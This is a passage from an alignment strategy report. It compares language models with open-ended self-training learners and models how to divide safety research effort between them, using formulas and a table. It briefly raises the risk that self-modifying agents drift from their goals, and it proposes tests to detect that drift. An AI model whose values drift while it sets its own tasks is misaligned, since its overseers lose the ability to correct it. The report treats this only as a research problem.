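The two sums aren't comparable, because the four firms are building data centres largely to serve customers they already have or expect soon. Much of that computing power isn't for training better language models, and the same data centres could also train an open-ended learner. SiliconANGLE names Google and Nvidia among Ineffable's investors, so some of the companies that profit most from language models have also bought a small stake in the alternative.

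Investors consider the size of the payoff as well as its probability. Suppose Ineffable would be worth $1 trillion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. About a 0.5% chance of success would then justify a valuation of $5.1 billion, even without the possibility that a larger company buys it for its staff. So an investor can back Ineffable while thinking it will almost certainly fail.

Investment also tends to follow success. Huang and Lin recall that Silver's approach was dominant at DeepMind for a period. Someone judging by investment and prestige in 2017 would probably have expected game-playing agents to lead to general AI, but language models overtook those agents within a few years.

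Spending matters in one respect, because an approach that needs enormous amounts of computation can't reach transformative AI first unless someone pays for it. Ineffable has raised enough money for early experiments, but not for a training run on the scale that developers expect by 2030.

### Language models as the base of open-ended systems

The two approaches seem more likely to merge than to produce the single winner that the opposing forecasts imply. Developers will probably keep adding features of open-ended learning to language models until the result is hard to assign to either approach. OMNI, Voyager and the Darwin Gödel Machine are early examples of this combination.

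DeepMind has moved the same way since AdA. Its *SIMA 2* (2025) is an agent for three-dimensional video games, a setting like the one in which AdA learned from scratch, but it is built on Gemini, the company's family of language models. After learning from human play, SIMA 2 can practise by itself on tasks that Gemini sets and scores.

Hughes and colleagues also expect this combination, arguing that the path to superhuman AI is to build open-ended systems on top of language models. Their paper is more a forecast of what developers will add to language models than a prediction that another approach will overtake them.

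There are practical reasons to combine the two. A language model can help an open-ended search choose what to pursue, as it did in OMNI. Once a model has used up the human text, further training needs new problems, which the model can write itself. Tworek complains that models don't learn continuously, but someone could add that ability without giving up pretraining.

If transformative AI comes from combining the two approaches, asking which came first would be misleading. Alignment researchers would need to understand both, including how a model acquires its values from text and post-training, and whether those values last while the system sets its own tasks and changes its weights.

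### A simple model of how to divide effort

The following model is an illustration made for this report, not a published estimate. Let $p$ be the chance that open-ended learners reach transformative AI first, and $1-p$ the chance that language models do. Let $x$ be the share of alignment effort that goes to open-ended learners. Let $t$ measure how well work transfers between the two, so that an hour spent on the kind of system that doesn't get there first is worth $t$ hours on the kind that does. For now, $t$ is the same in both directions.

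If language models come first, the useful share of all effort is $1-x+tx$. If open-ended learners come first, it is $x+t(1-x)$. The model assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of useful effort adds the same value, because the first researchers on a problem usually find the easiest results. The best division then maximises

$$(1-p)\ln(1-x+tx)+p\ln\bigl(x+t(1-x)\bigr)$$

At the maximum, moving an hour from one kind of system to the other gains exactly as much as it loses. This gives

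$$\frac{1-p}{1-x+tx}=\frac{p}{x+t(1-x)}$$

and solving for $x$ gives

$$x=\frac{p-t(1-p)}{1-t}$$

If this is negative, the best share is zero. The table shows the best share for several assumptions.

| Assumption | $t=0$ | $t=0.1$ | $t=0.25$ | $t=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.05$ | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $p=0.2$ | 20% | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| $p=0.2$, and failure with open-ended learners is twice as costly | 33% | 30% | 22% | 0% |
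| $p=0.4$ | 40% | 38% | 33% | 20% |

Without any transfer, the best share of effort for open-ended learners equals the probability that they reach transformative AI first. More transfer lowers that share, because some research on language models also applies to open-ended learners. At $p=0.2$ and $t=0.25$, a field that worked only on language models would still have a quarter of its effort count towards open-ended learners, and moving the first researcher to them would bring no net benefit.

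The third row doubles the weight on the case where open-ended learners come first. One might do this because such systems are harder to correct once something goes wrong, or lack habits learned from people. Doubling the weight has the same effect as raising $p$ from 20% to 33%.

With $p=0.2$ and equal costs, the present share, which is probably less than 1%, is about right if $t$ is at least 0.24 and too low otherwise. But the experiments on agents that change themselves are compatible with almost any value of $t$ in the table.

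The value of dividing effort well also depends heavily on transfer. At $p=0.2$, if nothing transfers, moving from a 1% share to the best share of 20% is worth as much as making the whole field 54% larger. If a tenth transfers, the best share is 13%, and moving to it from 1% is worth only as much as making the field 5% larger. The current imbalance would therefore be a serious mistake if findings about language models were useless for open-ended learners, but a fairly small one if even a modest part of them carried over. Part of this contrast comes from using a logarithm, which gives a very low value to having almost no useful research.

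Transfer may also be unequal. Let $t_1$ be the transfer from language models to open-ended learners and $t_2$ the transfer back. The best share is then

$$x=\frac{p}{1-t_2}-\frac{(1-p)\,t_1}{1-t_1}$$

With $p=0.2$ and $t_1=0.25$, the best share was zero when $t_2$ was also 0.25. If $t_2$ is 0.5, the best share rises to 13%. $t_2$ could be that high if open-ended methods are widely useful for ordinary models, as Rainbow Teaming, a method that searches for varied attacks on chatbots, suggests they might be. Working on open-ended learners would then be less risky, because much of the work's value would remain even if language models reached transformative AI first.

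The model can also include systems that combine both approaches. Suppose there is a chance $h$ that such a system comes first, and that a fraction $w$ of what researchers need to know about it comes from work on open-ended learning. If a purely open-ended learner has a chance of $q$, the formulas still hold with

$$p=q+wh$$

For example, suppose a learner like Ineffable's has a 5% chance of coming first and a combined system has a 50% chance. If 30% of the necessary knowledge about the combined system concerns open-ended learning, then $p=0.05+0.3\times0.5=0.2$. Most of the reason to study open-ended learning would then be its role in systems built on language models. This way of reaching 0.2 seems more plausible, on the record so far, than a 20% chance that a learner using no human data comes first.

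### When to do the work

The model treats the division of effort as a single choice, but researchers can change subject later. If Ineffable or someone else got striking results next year, many would presumably switch. This lowers the best share for now, because the field will know more about $p$ by then and will also be larger. Arb Research thinks the field grows by about 20% a year. At that rate, the next two years contain only about 8% of the work it will do over the next ten, so most of the effort can still be reassigned.

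But some work needs to start early. Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), explains what makes work on these risks more valuable early or late. Early research suffers from nearsightedness, because people may solve the wrong problem when they can't yet see what a distant risk will look like. But a field's direction is easier to change early, and training people or persuading others to join brings benefits for longer if it's done early. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people later won't make up for lost years.

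Ord concluded that people should start with work on direction, skills and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. For open-ended learning, this would mean training some researchers, building standard test environments and finding out how much transfers. The last of these is the most useful number in the model above, and it can be studied with existing systems. Detailed safety methods for a superlearner can probably wait until researchers better understand how it would work.

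In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt, like Christiano, gives extra weight to risks that may arrive soon, before many people are working on them. This weighting mostly favours work on language models, since they would be the most likely form of transformative AI if it arrived in the next few years. It also favours research on language models that keep learning, because developers could release those just as soon. It gives much less support to work on learners that start without human data, unless Ineffable progresses much faster than its investors expect.

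Suppose developers switched to self-directed learners, and these systems became dangerous two years later. If a safety method needed four years of sequential work, a field starting from nothing would miss the deadline no matter how many people it moved. Ten people who had already done the first two years of that work might finish in time. The simple model can't represent this because it is based on total hours, not their order. For this kind of work, going from zero to ten people could matter far more than going from ten to a hundred.

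Early alignment work could also speed up development of the systems it is meant to make safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as alignment research, but it also made chatbots far more useful, which drew money into the field. Learning how to stop a self-training agent from drifting would remove one of the main practical obstacles to selling such agents, and in effect raise $p$. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing work that reveals danger without improving performance much, such as tests that detect changes in an agent's goals or records of what an agent altered. A method that keeps a learner stable for months is harder to judge, because people trying to build a superlearner need it as much as people trying to make one safe.
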